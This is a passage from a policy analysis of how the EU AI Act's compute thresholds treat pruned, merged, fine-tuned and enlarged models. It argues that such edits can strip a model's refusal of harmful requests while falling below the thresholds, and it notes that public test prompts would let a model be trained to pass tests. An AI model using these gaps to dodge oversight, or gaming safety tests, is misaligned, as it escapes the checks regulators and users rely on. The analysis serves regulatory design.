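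The Code also reduces some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access, for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than an already assessed model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. A pruned model will often meet this condition because pruning has made it less capable. A qualifying model must also have no known difference from the assessed model, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The evidence on pruning makes a loss of refusal foreseeable, so a company should measure how well the pruned model still refuses harmful requests before relying on this provision.

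The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after the Commission gained these powers.

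### What a compute criterion misses

The guidelines estimate training computation for a standard large language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. If the parent has *P* parameters and trained on *D* tokens, and the modified model has *P*′ and trained on *D*′ more, the modification crosses the criterion when

$$\frac{6P'D'}{6PD} = \frac{P'}{P}\cdot\frac{D'}{D} > \frac{1}{3}$$

Pruning without healing involves no training, and neither does averaging two models' weights, even if one of them has lost its refusals. Healing a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a three-millionth of the lower fallback threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples, which badly damaged refusal in an experiment described earlier, also takes very little computation.

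The Commission chose the one-third criterion because a modification of that size should change what a model can do, and it admits that few modifications currently qualify. The criterion does not measure lost refusals. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, which could in principle cover a small edit that removes refusal from a very capable model, but a modifier who reads only the one-third figure would not realise this.

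Merging raises a different difficulty, which is how to count training computation. Under the guidelines, the computation used to train all the weights that went into a merged model counts towards whether it has systemic risk. Merging two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which crosses the threshold that neither model reaches alone. Most merges combine models fine-tuned from one parent, and the annex on computation gives no rule on whether to count their shared pretraining once or twice.

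Enlargement can cross the one-third line fairly quickly, because every token costs more in a bigger network. A developer who doubles a model's parameters reaches it after training on a sixth as many tokens as the parent saw. The *Nexusformer* model that grew from 240 million to 380 million parameters trained on 30% as many tokens as its parent but used about 48% as much computation. (It was far too small for the Act's duties to apply.)

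Enlarging a trained model can also keep a capable model below the systemic-risk threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected estimates that growing a model saves 20–76% of the computation needed to train an equally good one from scratch. Suppose training the parent took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training the enlarged version took another 4 × 10²⁴. The total, 8 × 10²⁴, is below the threshold. If growth saved half the computation, an equally capable model trained from scratch would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

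Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower EU threshold for enlarged models, of 5 × 10²⁴ operations or even 2 × 10²⁴. Their logic is sound, but the exact figures are uncertain because several of the compute savings come from small, old models, and they acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure those savings. The proposal also concerns capability, so it would bring more enlarged models under the rules without showing which had become less safe.

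One proposal for fine-tuning is that US rules start counting the extra computation once it exceeds 15% of the original, less than half the EU's threshold of one-third. The 15% figure is based on a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% when the extra computation reached 14.4%. Fine-tuning on 100 examples would fall below both thresholds.

### The case for lighter duties

Many of the merged models on public hubs are small and little used. Requiring a full risk assessment for each would stop most hobbyists and small firms from publishing, and would reveal little about models too weak to give dangerous help. People who remove refusals on purpose would ignore the requirement. The Commission similarly defends its high threshold by arguing that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

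The original developer is often better placed than the modifier to run the most demanding checks, because it has the harmful prompts, the trained graders and the original model's answers. It could also test in advance how its model responds to common kinds of pruning and merging, and give modifiers a standard set of tests. Some of the prompts would have to stay private, because publishing them all would make it easier to train a model to pass the tests.

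Small companies that follow the Code may already put less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for support. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 revision of how the EU applies the Act, also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations.

A basic comparison with the parent model takes far less work than searching for new jailbreaks or testing actions with tools, so effort is a weaker reason to skip it. Running 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts through both models produces 1,200 answers, which is little work for a computer that can already run them. If the judge's labels differ on 60 prompts, a person could read both answers to each, plus 100 other answers, in under four hours at a minute per answer.

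A rule could therefore require the basic comparison whenever someone releases a modified model commercially or to many users, and require the more demanding tests only when the model is capable enough to do serious harm. That would match the risk more closely than a rule based on the amount of computation. It would still rely on developers to report the results honestly, and a small firm with a release date to meet has a reason not to test thoroughly.
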